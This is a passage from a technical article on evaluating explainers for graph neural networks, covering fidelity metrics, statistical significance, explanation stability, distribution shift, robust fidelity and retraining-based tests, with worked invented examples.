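If a target's computation graph has eight edges and the budget is ten, the random baseline and every explainer that returns as many edges as the budget allows will return all eight, so they all get the same scores.

Such targets reduce the measured differences between explainers. In an invented sample of 100 nodes, 40 have neighbourhoods that fit inside the budget, and every explainer has a Fid+ of 0.80 on them. On the other 60, explainer A scores 0.70 and explainer B scores 0.50. The averages over all 100 nodes are 0.74 and 0.62, a gap of 0.12 compared with 0.20 on the 60 nodes alone. Including the 40 nodes also raises the random baseline, which makes both explainers look closer to chance.

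This can affect most of the targets in Tree-Cycles, a common benchmark that attaches six-node cycles to a binary tree. In a three-layer network, if one edge joins a cycle to the tree and we ignore the few random edges that the benchmark adds, the cycle node furthest from the tree has only the six cycle edges within three hops. The next two nodes have seven edges each, and the two after that have at most ten, unless another cycle is attached to the same tree node. Only the node that touches the tree usually has more than ten. A top-10 budget that counts each link once therefore covers every nearby edge for five of the six nodes, so we can't use those nodes to compare explainers.

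Neighbourhoods are much larger on BA-Shapes. Lučić gives an average of 1,106 edges, compared with 19 on Tree-Cycles and 34 on Tree-Grid, which uses three-by-three grids as motifs. An evaluator can check for the problem by counting the targets whose neighbourhoods are no larger than the budget, then either report those targets separately or leave them out for every explainer.

### Correct and wrong predictions

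On five real datasets, Amara and colleagues scored the explainers separately on nodes the model predicted correctly and nodes it predicted wrongly. Scores generally dropped when the model was wrong, and they judged only Saliency able to explain the model's behaviour on those nodes. They conclude that all studies with an imperfect model are "naturally biased towards gradient-based methods", because such studies mix correct and wrong predictions.

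Part of the drop could come from the formula. Under the phenomenon focus, a change from one wrong class to another scores 0. Suppose removing the explanation changes 60% of predictions for both correctly classified and misclassified papers on Cora, and the new prediction for a misclassified paper is equally likely to be any of the other six classes. Fid+ is then 0.60 for the correctly classified papers but only 0.10 for the misclassified ones, even though the explainer did equally well on both. Under the model focus, both scores are 0.60.

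The effect of mixing correct and wrong predictions also depends on the model's accuracy, which determines how much weight the wrong ones have. In the next table, Saliency trails another explainer by 0.05 on correct predictions and leads by 0.30 on wrong ones. These differences are invented, but the accuracies come from the networks that Amara and colleagues trained.

| Dataset | Model accuracy | Saliency's lead when the groups are mixed |
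|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.926 | −0.02 |
| Cora | 0.803 | +0.02 |
| Actor | 0.286 | +0.20 |

Mixing reverses this ranking only if accuracy is below about 86%. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the advantage on wrong predictions would have to be much larger to reverse the ranking, so the claim can't hold equally for every imperfect model.

Another result from the same paper counts against the claim. When Amara and colleagues compared Saliency with Occlusion on each dataset, Saliency did worse on Actor, Wisconsin and Facebook under the model focus. The model was usually wrong on Actor, and it was wrong about 46% of the time on Wisconsin. If wrong predictions strongly favoured Saliency, it should have done better than Occlusion on these datasets. Datasets differ in other ways too, so this doesn't rule out the effect, but it suggests that other factors can outweigh it.

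The evidence also applies more to Saliency than to gradient-based explainers as a group. Amara and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM too, and neither kept its performance on wrong predictions as Saliency did. Nerini and colleagues, who used measures other than fidelity, found that Integrated Gradients and a related method that multiplies each input by its gradient did best overall, including on regression tasks. Regression models predict a number, so mixing correct and wrong classifications can't explain the regression result.

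Mixing correct and wrong predictions can therefore change a ranking, but the evidence doesn't show that it generally favours gradient-based methods. Including wrong predictions isn't always a mistake, since anyone debugging a model needs explanations for its errors. Reporting the two groups separately shows whether the ranking depends on the mix, without having to generate more explanations.

### How large a difference has to be

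Even a random sample gives a slightly different score each time. Suppose explainer A has a label-counting Fid+ of 0.60 on 100 nodes, and explainer B has 0.50. If the evaluator had tested them on two independent samples of 100, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100} + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{100}} = 0.07$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from −0.04 to 0.24, so the data are compatible with A being far better than B or slightly worse.

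Testing both explainers on the same nodes is more precise, because nodes that are easy or hard for both no longer affect the difference. The evaluator then needs to know how often the explainers disagreed:

| | B changes the prediction | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A changes the prediction | 40 nodes | 20 nodes |
| A does not | 10 nodes | 30 nodes |

Only the 20 nodes where A alone succeeded and the 10 where B alone succeeded matter for the comparison. Calling these counts $b$ and $c$, with $n$ nodes in total, the standard error is

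$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{30 - 1}}{100} \approx 0.054$$

The interval is now −0.01 to 0.21. McNemar's exact test treats each disagreement as a coin toss, as it would be if the explainers were equally good. The p-value is the chance that 30 tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 10, in either direction. It is about 0.10, so neither explainer is clearly better by the usual threshold of 0.05. If 200 nodes produced the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.01.

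The two averages aren't enough to run this test. If A alone had succeeded on 12 nodes and B alone on 2, the scores could still be 0.60 and 0.50, but the p-value would be about 0.01 with only 100 nodes. Readers therefore can't judge the difference properly from a paper that publishes only averages, but they could from a file with one row per target. For the probability version of Fid+, the evaluator subtracts B's drop from A's on each node and divides the standard deviation of those differences by $\sqrt{n}$ to get the standard error of the mean difference.

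When an evaluator compares many explainers, some differences will look convincing by chance. Amara and colleagues compared twelve explainers, which make 66 pairs. If all twelve were equally good, testing every pair at the 0.05 level would still produce about three false differences on average. The evaluator can reduce this number by using a stricter threshold, or by choosing the few comparisons that matter before they see the results.

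A published "±" may not include uncertainty from the choice of nodes. Xian and colleagues report a fidelity of 9.24 ± 0.24 points for SubgraphX on 20 Cora nodes. If 0.24 were the standard error across those nodes, their scores would have a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points, which is implausibly small given that a single node can score anywhere from −100 to 100. The 0.24 more likely describes variation across repeated runs on the same 20 nodes.

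Amara and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds and took the small variation between runs as proof that their evaluation is robust. However, they show the variation only for an average over all the real datasets. If ten datasets vary independently and by similar amounts, their average varies only about a third as much as each one does. Repeating runs is also no substitute for testing more nodes. For example, a deterministic explainer run five times on the same 100 nodes gives the same 100 results each time.

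### Nodes that share a neighbourhood

The calculations above treat nodes as independent, but the computation graphs of nodes in one graph often share edges. If two papers in Cora both cite a third, the third paper's links are in both computation graphs. An explainer that misjudges those links may fail on both targets, so the second failure adds little information.

The neighbourhoods of test nodes can overlap heavily. On BA-Shapes, Lučić reports an average neighbourhood of 304 nodes in a graph of 700. Two random selections of 304 nodes would share about 132. On Tree-Cycles, the average neighbourhood contains 19 of the 871 nodes. Random selections of that size would rarely share any nodes, but nodes in the same cycle have nearly identical neighbourhoods.

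A standard formula from survey statistics shows the cost. If targets come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose the 100 nodes in the invented comparison consisted of all five nodes from each of 20 houses, and the difference between A and B had a correlation of 0.5 within a house. The factor is then 3, so the 100 nodes give about as much information as 33 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.054 to 0.093, which is almost as large as the difference.

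Choosing one node per motif avoids most of this problem on synthetic graphs, at least where neighbourhoods are small. On real graphs, an evaluator can choose targets that are far apart. The $k$-hop neighbourhoods of two nodes share no nodes if the two are more than $2k$ hops apart, so for a two-layer network the distance has to be at least five. Few such pairs may exist in a dense graph like Squirrel, and choosing only distant nodes could favour those at the periphery of the graph. An evaluator can also divide the graph into communities and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole communities instead of single nodes. Graph classification mostly avoids the problem because each target is a separate graph.

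### Random seeds and trained explainers

Some explainers give a different answer each time they run. GNNExplainer, for example, starts from a random mask and may select different edges. Kosan and colleagues ran five explainers with three seeds each on the same trained model and compared their ten-edge explanations by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. Two of these explanations with three edges in common have a similarity of 3/17, or 0.18.

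The table shows the range of results for two of the explainers. The "other architecture" columns compare explanations for a graph convolutional network with those for three other types of graph neural network. The random column is calculated for two random ten-edge selections from a graph of average size.

| Dataset | Edges per graph | Random | GNNExplainer, other seed | GNNExplainer, other architecture | RCExplainer, other seed | RCExplainer, other architecture |
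|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.81–0.85 |
| MUTAG | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.47–0.76 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.19 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.46–0.56 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.71–0.94 | 0.49–0.53 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.37–0.42 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.17 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.26–0.33 |

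RCExplainer was much more stable across seeds. GNNExplainer's similarity falls steadily as the graphs get larger, so its high value on AIDS is at least partly due to the ten-edge budget. Ten edges are more than half of the edges in an average AIDS molecule, and any graph with ten or fewer edges automatically gets a perfect similarity. GNNExplainer's explanations also changed almost as much with a new seed as with a new architecture, so getting different explanations from a single run on each of two models wouldn't show that the models work differently.

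Fidelity varied much less than the explanations did. Kosan and colleagues found that the quality of GNNExplainer's explanations stayed stable across runs, and inferred that many predictions have several explanations of similar quality. An average fidelity score can therefore be reproducible even when the explanation for a particular molecule isn't. A user who wants to act on a single explanation should run the explainer several times and check which edges recur.

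Nerini and colleagues report far higher stability for GNNExplainer's edge scores, between 0.96 and 0.99. They compare soft masks instead of the selected edges. After scaling each mask to length 1, they calculate

$$1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2 \rVert_2}{2}$$

where $\hat{s}_1$ and $\hat{s}_2$ are the scaled masks from two runs. Suppose one run gives ten edges a weight of 0.51 and ten others 0.49, and another run reverses these weights. The formula gives 0.98, but the two top-10 explanations have no edges in common. Even two masks that give weight to entirely different edges score 0.29, as long as no weights are negative. High stability by this measure doesn't guarantee that a user will see the same short list twice.

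Gradient-based methods scored 1.00 because they involve no randomness. Being reproducible doesn't necessarily make their explanations right, since Personalized PageRank is equally reproducible even though it ignores the model.

Kosan and colleagues also added a few random edges to each graph and measured how much the explanations changed. Explainers trained on many graphs, such as PGExplainer and RCExplainer, were more stable than those that fit a new mask to each graph, such as GNNExplainer. All the explainers were affected to some degree, most of all on the dense graphs of IMDB-B.

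The scores of trained explainers can also depend on which targets were used to fit them. Kosan and colleagues fitted theirs on 80% of the graphs and then scored them on the whole dataset, so the explainers had already seen most of the scored graphs. The results were similar when they scored only the unseen test graphs, which suggests that having seen the graphs before made little difference in that study. GNNExplainer can't have this problem in the same form because it fits each graph separately.

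In node classification, holding out test nodes may not be enough. If PGExplainer learns from the top node of a house and is then tested on a shoulder node of the same house, most of the relevant edges were already in its training data. A better test would hold out whole houses, or whole regions of a real graph, and refit the explainer on several different sets of nodes to see how much its score changes.

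## Does a changed prediction show that the explanation was right?

Fidelity scores come from running a trained model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with molecules that cause mutations. Chemists often attribute this effect to the NO₂ group, which has two edges, one from the nitrogen atom to each oxygen. To calculate Fid−, the evaluator runs the model on those two edges alone, but the molecules in the training data have about 31 edges on average. The model never had to learn what to predict for a two-edge graph, so its prediction may have little to do with mutations. (Zheng and colleagues call the dataset MUTAG, but it is the collection of 4,337 molecules that Kosan and colleagues call Mutagenicity.)

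This difference between the altered inputs and the training inputs is called distribution shift, and it can make both fidelity scores misleading. A correct explanation gets a bad Fid− if the model fails on tiny graphs, and a wrong one gets a good Fid+ if deleting it leaves an unusual graph that happens to change the prediction.

Zheng and colleagues show both errors on one molecule. Keeping only the true explanation lowered the probability of the correct label by 0.627, while keeping only a wrong explanation, ten edge changes away, raised it by 0.030. The wrong explanation also had the better Fid+ score, 0.697 against 0.619. They picked this molecule to make the point, so it shows that these errors can happen but not how often.

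They also construct a classifier that makes the error unavoidable. Suppose, with some numbers invented for illustration, that every graph has 100 nodes and about 500 random edges, and some graphs also contain a cycle through all 100 nodes. The classifier predicts "cycle" if the cycle is present and the graph has at least 250 edges. Every graph in the dataset has more than 250 edges, so the cycle is the whole explanation. Deleting the cycle changes the prediction, so Fid+ is 1. Keeping only the cycle leaves 100 edges, which is too few, so the prediction changes again and Fid− is also 1, its worst possible score.

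Someone could defend that Fid−, since the classifier does require 250 edges and the explanation leaves this out. The omission is a fault only if the user cares how the model treats graphs that never occur. A chemist probably doesn't, but someone worried about an attacker feeding odd graphs to a fraud detector might.

### Removing a few edges at a time

As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose altering the graph much less. To compute their version of Fid+, the evaluator selects each edge of the explanation with probability $\alpha_1$, deletes the selected edges from the full graph, runs the model and records the drop in predicted probability. The evaluator repeats this with new random selections and averages the drops.

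For Fid−, the evaluator keeps the whole explanation and also keeps each of the other edges with probability $\alpha_2$. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}_{\alpha_1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(f(G_i)_{c_i} - f\big(G_i \setminus E^{(m)}_{\alpha_1}(S_i)\big)_{c_i}\right)$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{-}_{\alpha_2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(f(G_i)_{c_i} - f\big(S_i \cup E^{(m)}_{\alpha_2}(G_i \setminus S_i)\big)_{c_i}\right)$$

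where $E^{(m)}_{\alpha}(\cdot)$ is the $m$-th random selection of edges, each included with probability $\alpha$, and $M$ is the number of samples per target. The other symbols have the same meaning as in the ordinary formulas.

An invented graph has 30 edges, ten of them in the explanation. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the evaluator removes one explanation edge on average, which leaves 29 edges. With $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, the evaluator keeps all ten explanation edges and about 18 of the other 20, which leaves 28. The ordinary metrics would leave 20 edges in the first case and ten in the second. If the original probability is 0.90 and four samples for Fid+ give 0.90, 0.85, 0.82 and 0.71, the drops are 0, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.19, and the robust Fid+ is their mean, 0.08. The first drop is 0 because the random selection happened to be empty. Robust scores are usually much smaller than ordinary ones, so the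 two can't be compared on the same scale.

Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary metrics, because the evaluator deletes the whole explanation for Fid+ and everything else for Fid−. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, the evaluator deletes nothing, so there is no distribution shift, but both scores are 0 for every explanation and every model. Useful values of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ must therefore lie between these extremes.

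The paper's wording is inconsistent. It calls $\alpha$ an "edge erasure probability", but defines it as the probability that the random selection includes an edge. The name fits $\alpha_1$, because the evaluator deletes the selected edges for Fid+, but for Fid− the evaluator keeps them, so $\alpha_2$ is the probability of keeping an edge. An implementer who read $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ as an erasure probability would delete nine-tenths of the surrounding graph and bring back most of the shift.

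The robust version handles the cycle example correctly. Deleting about ten of the cycle's 100 edges breaks the cycle but leaves a graph of normal size, so the prediction changes and Fid+ stays close to 1. Keeping the cycle and 90% of the other edges leaves well over 500 edges, so the prediction stays the same and Fid− is 0.

### A test on damaged explanations

To test whether the robust metrics are better in practice, Zheng and colleagues damaged ground-truth explanations by known amounts. They deleted 0% to 90% of the true edges and added 0% to 90% of the irrelevant edges, using six levels for each. For each of the 36 combinations, they generated ten damaged explanations and averaged their scores, using 50 samples for each robust score, with $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$.

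They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the scores with the edit distance, which is the number of edge changes that separate an explanation from the ground truth. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. As the edit distance grows, Fid+ should fall and Fid− should rise, so their ideal correlations are −1 and 1, respectively. The table gives results for two types of graph neural network, the graph convolutional network (GCN) and the graph isomorphism network (GIN).

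| Model and dataset | Fid+, ordinary | Fid+, robust | Fid−, ordinary | Fid−, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
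| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

For GCN on Tree-Cycles, ordinary Fid+ had a correlation of 0.229, so it tended slightly to give higher scores to explanations that were missing more of the true edges. Robust Fid+ had a correlation of −0.990. In seven of the eight rows, the robust metrics ranked the levels of damage almost perfectly, while ordinary Fid+ had the wrong sign in four.

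The test is easier than it looks, though. Because fidelity ignores size, Zheng and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each amount of added edges and averaged the six results. Each correlation is therefore based on only six levels of damage, with scores averaged over many explanations. Five perfect rankings and one with a single neighbouring pair swapped would give an average of −0.990. The test doesn't show that robust fidelity can rank two explanations of one molecule, or that it penalizes irrelevant edges. The damage was also random, while real explainers tend to repeat the same kind of mistake.

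For GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions got the order completely or almost completely backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN, which was designed for graph classification, may generalize poorly to classifying nodes. But GIN reached 97% accuracy on their Tree-Grid test nodes and GCN 94%, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. GIN may instead predict the labels from something other than the complete grid, in which case edit distance would be the wrong standard and the fidelity scores might be right.

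### What the choice of α assumes

Zheng and colleagues chose 0.1 and 0.9 after trying five values of each parameter with GCN. The choice matters because, on Tree-Cycles, the correlation for robust Fid+ becomes positive once $\alpha_1$ exceeds about 0.2. They could see this because they had ground-truth explanations, which people who use fidelity usually lack.

Their theoretical argument for small changes assumes that each class has its own motif and that the model gets less reliable as a graph moves away from typical ones. The probability that the model agrees with the best possible classifier is

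$$\left(\frac{1}{d+1}\right)^{\delta}$$

where $d$ is the number of edges by which the graph differs from the nearest typical graph, and $\delta$ sets how fast reliability falls. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the probability is 0.93 after one edge change and 0.79 after ten. Under these and some further conditions, the published proof shows that a lower bound on robust Fid+ minus robust Fid− rises as explanations improve, which is weaker than showing that the score itself rises.

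The formula counts changed edges but doesn't depend on which ones changed. Deleting a single bond outside a ring splits a molecule in two. Kosan and colleagues measured how often molecules were connected in RCExplainer's counterfactual explanations on Mutagenicity, which changed only about one edge each. If the altered molecules had been connected as often as those in the original data, about 233 would have been in one piece, but only 70 were. Changing one edge can therefore produce a kind of graph that hardly ever occurs in training.

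A small $\alpha_1$ also works poorly when the evidence is small or redundant. If the explanation is a two-edge nitro group, a sample leaves both edges in place with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so about 40 of the 50 samples rerun the original molecule. Suppose instead that a molecule has two nitro groups, either of which is enough for the prediction, and that a group stops working if it loses an edge. The correct explanation contains both groups. The ordinary test deletes both and gets a large Fid+. In the robust test, each group has a 19% chance of losing an edge, so both are damaged in only 0.19 × 0.19, or about 4%, of samples, and the correct explanation gets a robust Fid+ of at most 0.04. Choosing a small $\alpha_1$ assumes that single edges matter to the model and that slight damage ranks explanations in the same order as complete deletion.

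An evaluator without ground truth can check how unusual the altered graphs are. On BA-2motifs, Zheng and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to represent each graph by two numbers. The explanations alone and the graphs with their explanations removed lay far from the original graphs, while the graphs altered with $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ or $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ overlapped with the originals. The evaluator could use the largest change that keeps the altered graphs overlapping with the originals, although an autoencoder may represent two graphs similarly when the model being explained does not. Reporting scores for several values of $\alpha$ would show whether the ranking depends on $\alpha$.

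Robust fidelity takes less computation than the other remedies and needs no retraining, though it took about 4 to 17 times as long as the ordinary metrics, depending on the model and dataset. It still requires a size budget, because a larger explanation loses more edges in each sample.

### Retraining on what is left

A more drastic solution is to train the model on the altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The evaluator deletes the most important features from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on such inputs, their unfamiliarity can't explain a fall in accuracy, so the deleted features must have contained information about the label. *GInX-Eval* (2023)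 applies this idea to graphs, but fine-tunes the existing model instead of training a new one.

GNNX-BENCH, the benchmark by Kosan and colleagues, takes a similar approach with two reproducibility scores. Reproducibility+ is the test accuracy of a model trained only on the explanations, divided by the accuracy of the original model. Reproducibility− is the same ratio for a model trained on the graphs with the explanations removed. If the explanations contained all the information about the label, Reproducibility+ would be about 1 and Reproducibility− would be low.

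Kosan and colleagues found that Reproducibility− stayed close to 1 for most explainers and datasets, even after they removed the ten highest-scoring edges from every graph. They conclude in their appendix that explainers "hardly capture the real cause" of the predictions, but their evidence doesn't establish this. In the invented film-review example, "Cannes" was the faithful explanation of the classifier's prediction. If the evaluator deletes "Cannes" from all the reviews and trains a new classifier, it will learn from other words, like "moving", and may be just as accurate. The retraining test would then wrongly count the faithful explanation as a failure.

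The main objection to retraining is that it evaluates a different model from the one that needed explaining. In their conclusions, Kosan and colleagues interpret the results more carefully, saying that explainers find particular signals the model uses and miss other signals in the data. That result is useful to someone who wants to know what makes molecules mutagenic, and retraining is a suitable test for that purpose, but not for finding out why a particular model flagged a particular molecule. Fine-tuning reduces the problem because the new model starts from the old one's weights, but that model can still learn to use evidence that the old one ignored.

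Reproducibility+ has the opposite weakness, because the way an explainer chooses its explanations can reveal the label. When Kosan and colleagues trained a network on single-edge explanations from SubgraphX on Mutagenicity, it was 1.11 times as accurate as the original. The original was about 87% accurate, so the new network would be about 97% accurate from one edge per molecule. They warn that the SubgraphX results are unreliable because they cover only a few graphs. But the ratio could also exceed 1 because SubgraphX had access to the original model's prediction. It could tend to select one kind of bond for molecules predicted to be mutagenic and another for the rest. The new network could learn this pattern even if neither bond had anything to do with mutations.

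Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing 12 explainers at eight sizes takes 96 training runs, before repeating any with different random seeds. The evaluator also needs an explanation for every training graph, which for SubgraphX on Mutagenicity would take more than a week. The result describes a whole set of explanations, so a user can't tell from it whether to trust a particular one.

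### Training the model for the test in advance

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examine the same problem on text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They first question the usual argument for ROAR, that an evaluator can't tell whether a prediction changed because of lost information or distribution shift. They reply that, for a single trained model, the prediction clearly changed because the evaluator replaced some words. Asking what the model would have predicted if such inputs had been in-distribution means asking about a different model.

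Hase and colleagues still think the shift is a problem, for a different reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data. On inputs unlike its training data, a model's output depends heavily on its random starting weights and training settings, which then also influence the explanation and its score. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from earlier work, because the explanations convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

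Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To score an explanation, the evaluator replaces the word with a mask token, which never appeared in that training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models trained with different seeds both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.20 and the other 0.80. Comprehensiveness, the drop in probability, is then 0.75 for the first model and 0.15 for the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

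An evaluator can check any fidelity score by training the same network with several seeds and comparing the networks' predictions on the altered inputs. If the networks agree on the original inputs but disagree on the altered ones, much of the score is due to chance in training. The evaluator can reuse these networks for every explainer.

Hase and colleagues propose a remedy called Counterfactual Training. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Random selection is a compromise, because running explainers throughout training would take too much computation. When the remaining tokens contain no evidence, the model does best by giving each class a probability of about its frequency. A lower probability after deletion is then a learned response to missing evidence rather than an accident.

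The models became much less sensitive to the deletions, and accuracy fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Hase and colleagues also compared several ways to remove tokens, including deleting them, replacing them with a mask token or zeros, and hiding them from the attention mechanism. Some produced less unusual inputs than others, but changing the training was much more effective than changing the removal method.

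Counterfactual Training answers the objection about evaluating a different model only if the organization deploys the model trained this way. The evaluator can then score individual explanations of the deployed model. If someone instead trains a second model just for the audit, the objection still applies. Hase and colleagues raise it against EVAL-X, which trains a separate model only for evaluation. Counterfactual Training also requires the training data and control over training, which an outside auditor may not have.

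### Attacking the rest of the graph or filling the gap

Some methods avoid both retraining and large deletions. OAR, from *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (2023), tests adversarial robustness. Such tests generally keep the explanation fixed and search for changes elsewhere that alter the prediction. If a small change to supposedly irrelevant edges alters the prediction, the explanation is incomplete.

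An adversarial search is a demanding test of sufficiency, but neural networks are often sensitive to tiny changes that exploit their quirks. The search may find one of these changes even when the explanation is good, especially if the search isn't kept close to realistic graphs. Zheng and colleagues avoided adversarial methods because the results of these methods can depend on randomly initialized parameters, which is a more practical concern.

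The evaluator can also replace the deleted part with something realistic. For text, this can mean averaging the model's predictions over plausible replacement words. Suppose a classifier gives "A moving film" a 0.95 probability of being positive. A language model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to "dull", "new" and "lovely" as replacements for "moving", and the classifier's outputs for the three new sentences are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.97. The weighted average is about 0.55, so the drop is 0.40. All three sentences are normal English, but the score now depends on the language model as well as the classifier. If the replacements had been mostly words of praise, the drop would have been smaller.

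On graphs, researchers have used this idea mainly to generate explanations. MixupExplainer and ProxyExplainer build more typical graphs around a candidate explanation, and D4Explainer uses a generative model. Using such a model for evaluation is particularly risky with Fid−. If it builds a realistic molecule around a nitro group, it may add other structures that often occur in mutagenic molecules, and the prediction would then stay the same partly because of those additions. The evaluator also has to train the generator and check that it works, which is difficult for large or unusual graphs.

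### Explaining a more robust copy

Distribution shift can also distort the search for an explanation, not just its evaluation. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer search by running the model on graphs with soft edge weights, although the model was usually trained on graphs in which every edge has a weight of 1. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) give an example from BA-2motifs in which their network classified a graph correctly, but got it wrong when they reduced the weights to 0.9 on the motif's edges and 0.3 on the others. Those weights make a good explanation because they emphasize the right edges, but the model's error leads the explainer away from them.

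Chen and colleagues respond by explaining a surrogate, a second model that can handle soft weights. Their method, STORE, runs an ordinary explainer and keeps a large set of edges. It then makes copies of the training graphs with random weights, high on average for the selected edges and low for the rest, and trains the surrogate on the originals and the copies. The explainer runs again on the surrogate, and the process repeats with a smaller set of edges. Three rounds or fewer are usually enough.

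Chen and colleagues tested STORE with five explainers on five datasets. With GCN, it improved recovery of the ground-truth edges in 23 of the 25 cases. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1, PGExplainer rose from 0.533 to 0.774 on MUTAG, but many of the other gains were small compared with the variation between seeds. STORE also improved PGExplainer's robust fidelity on all five datasets where they measured it. On GraphSST2, for example, robust Fid+ rose from 0.008 to 0.011. They kept the defaults of 0.1 and 0.9, which helps explain such low values, because a three-edge explanation of a short sentence would stay intact in 73% of samples.

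The surrogate's explanations may not apply to the original model. Chen and colleagues prove that the two models share an explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy and the task has a unique explanation that doesn't change when the graph gains other edges. These assumptions exclude many of the cases people use explainers to find, such as a model that gets the right answer from a misleading pattern.

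Their results on MUTAG contain a possible example. The original network was still accurate when the explanation's edges had low weights and the other edges had high ones, and they suggest that it may exploit spurious patterns in the background. After the additional training, the surrogate relied more on the explanation's edges. That makes it a better model in one sense but a worse guide to the original, because it may no longer have the flaw that an explanation should reveal. Better recovery of ground truth is a measure of accuracy, not of faithfulness to the original model. Scoring the surrogate's explanations on the original model would be a more relevant check.

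### Networks that explain themselves

Self-explaining networks may not avoid these problems, even though they produce an explanation as part of each prediction. In a common design, a selector takes the whole graph as input and picks a few edges, and a classifier makes the prediction from those edges alone. The explanation therefore appears faithful by construction, but Hase and colleagues recall a criticism of similar text models, that the selected words may reflect a decision the model has already made.

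In an invented example, a selector passes a single carbon–carbon bond to the classifier when it finds a nitro group, and a single carbon–hydrogen bond otherwise. The classifier learns to predict "mutagenic" from the first and "not mutagenic" from the second. The network is accurate, but its explanation for a mutagenic molecule is an irrelevant carbon–carbon bond that only signals that the selector found a nitro group. By the standard in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), this explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the nitro group.

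The explanation can still pass the usual tests. Given only the carbon–carbon bond, the classifier predicts "mutagenic", so Fid− is a perfect 0. Running the selector too gives the same result if it must always pass on a bond, because only one is available. For Fid+, the result depends on which part of the network the evaluator runs. If the evaluator gives the rest of the molecule directly to the classifier, the classifier receives about 30 bonds after being trained on only one at a time. This distribution shift may well change its prediction, which would make Fid+ perfect too.

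If the evaluator runs the whole network instead, the selector still finds the nitro group and passes along another carbon–carbon bond. The prediction stays the same, so Fid+ is 0. This is a warning sign, but faithful explanations also score 0 when a molecule contains a second, equally good piece of evidence.

Changing the edges outside the explanation is more revealing, and robust Fid− does this to some extent. With $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, it breaks the two-edge nitro group in 19% of samples, and the whole network then changes its prediction. The coded explanation therefore has a label-counting robust Fid− of 0.19, while the nitro group itself would score 0. A randomly chosen bond from outside the nitro group would also score 0.19, even though that score looks respectable by itself.

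## Why do explainers rank differently from one dataset to the next?

Amara and colleagues compared explainers on three kinds of graph, and a different explainer ranked first on each. They ranked the explainers by characterization score, using ten-edge explanations on the public datasets and the eBay dataset.

| | Synthetic motif graphs | Public datasets | eBay transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of datasets | 5 | 10 | 1 |
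| Features per node | One constant, the same for all nodes | 500 to 4,714 | 114 for transactions, all zeros for other nodes |
| Test nodes | Motif nodes | Nodes from the test set | Frauds that the model caught |
| Winner | Personalized PageRank | Saliency | GNNExplainer |

Personalized PageRank won on the synthetic graphs, but it ignores the trained model, so its win reflects the design of those graphs more than its ability to explain a model. Saliency won on the public datasets but had one of the lowest accuracies against the planted motifs on every synthetic graph. Explainers that alter the input and rerun the model generally beat gradient-based ones on the eBay data, the reverse of the result on the public datasets.

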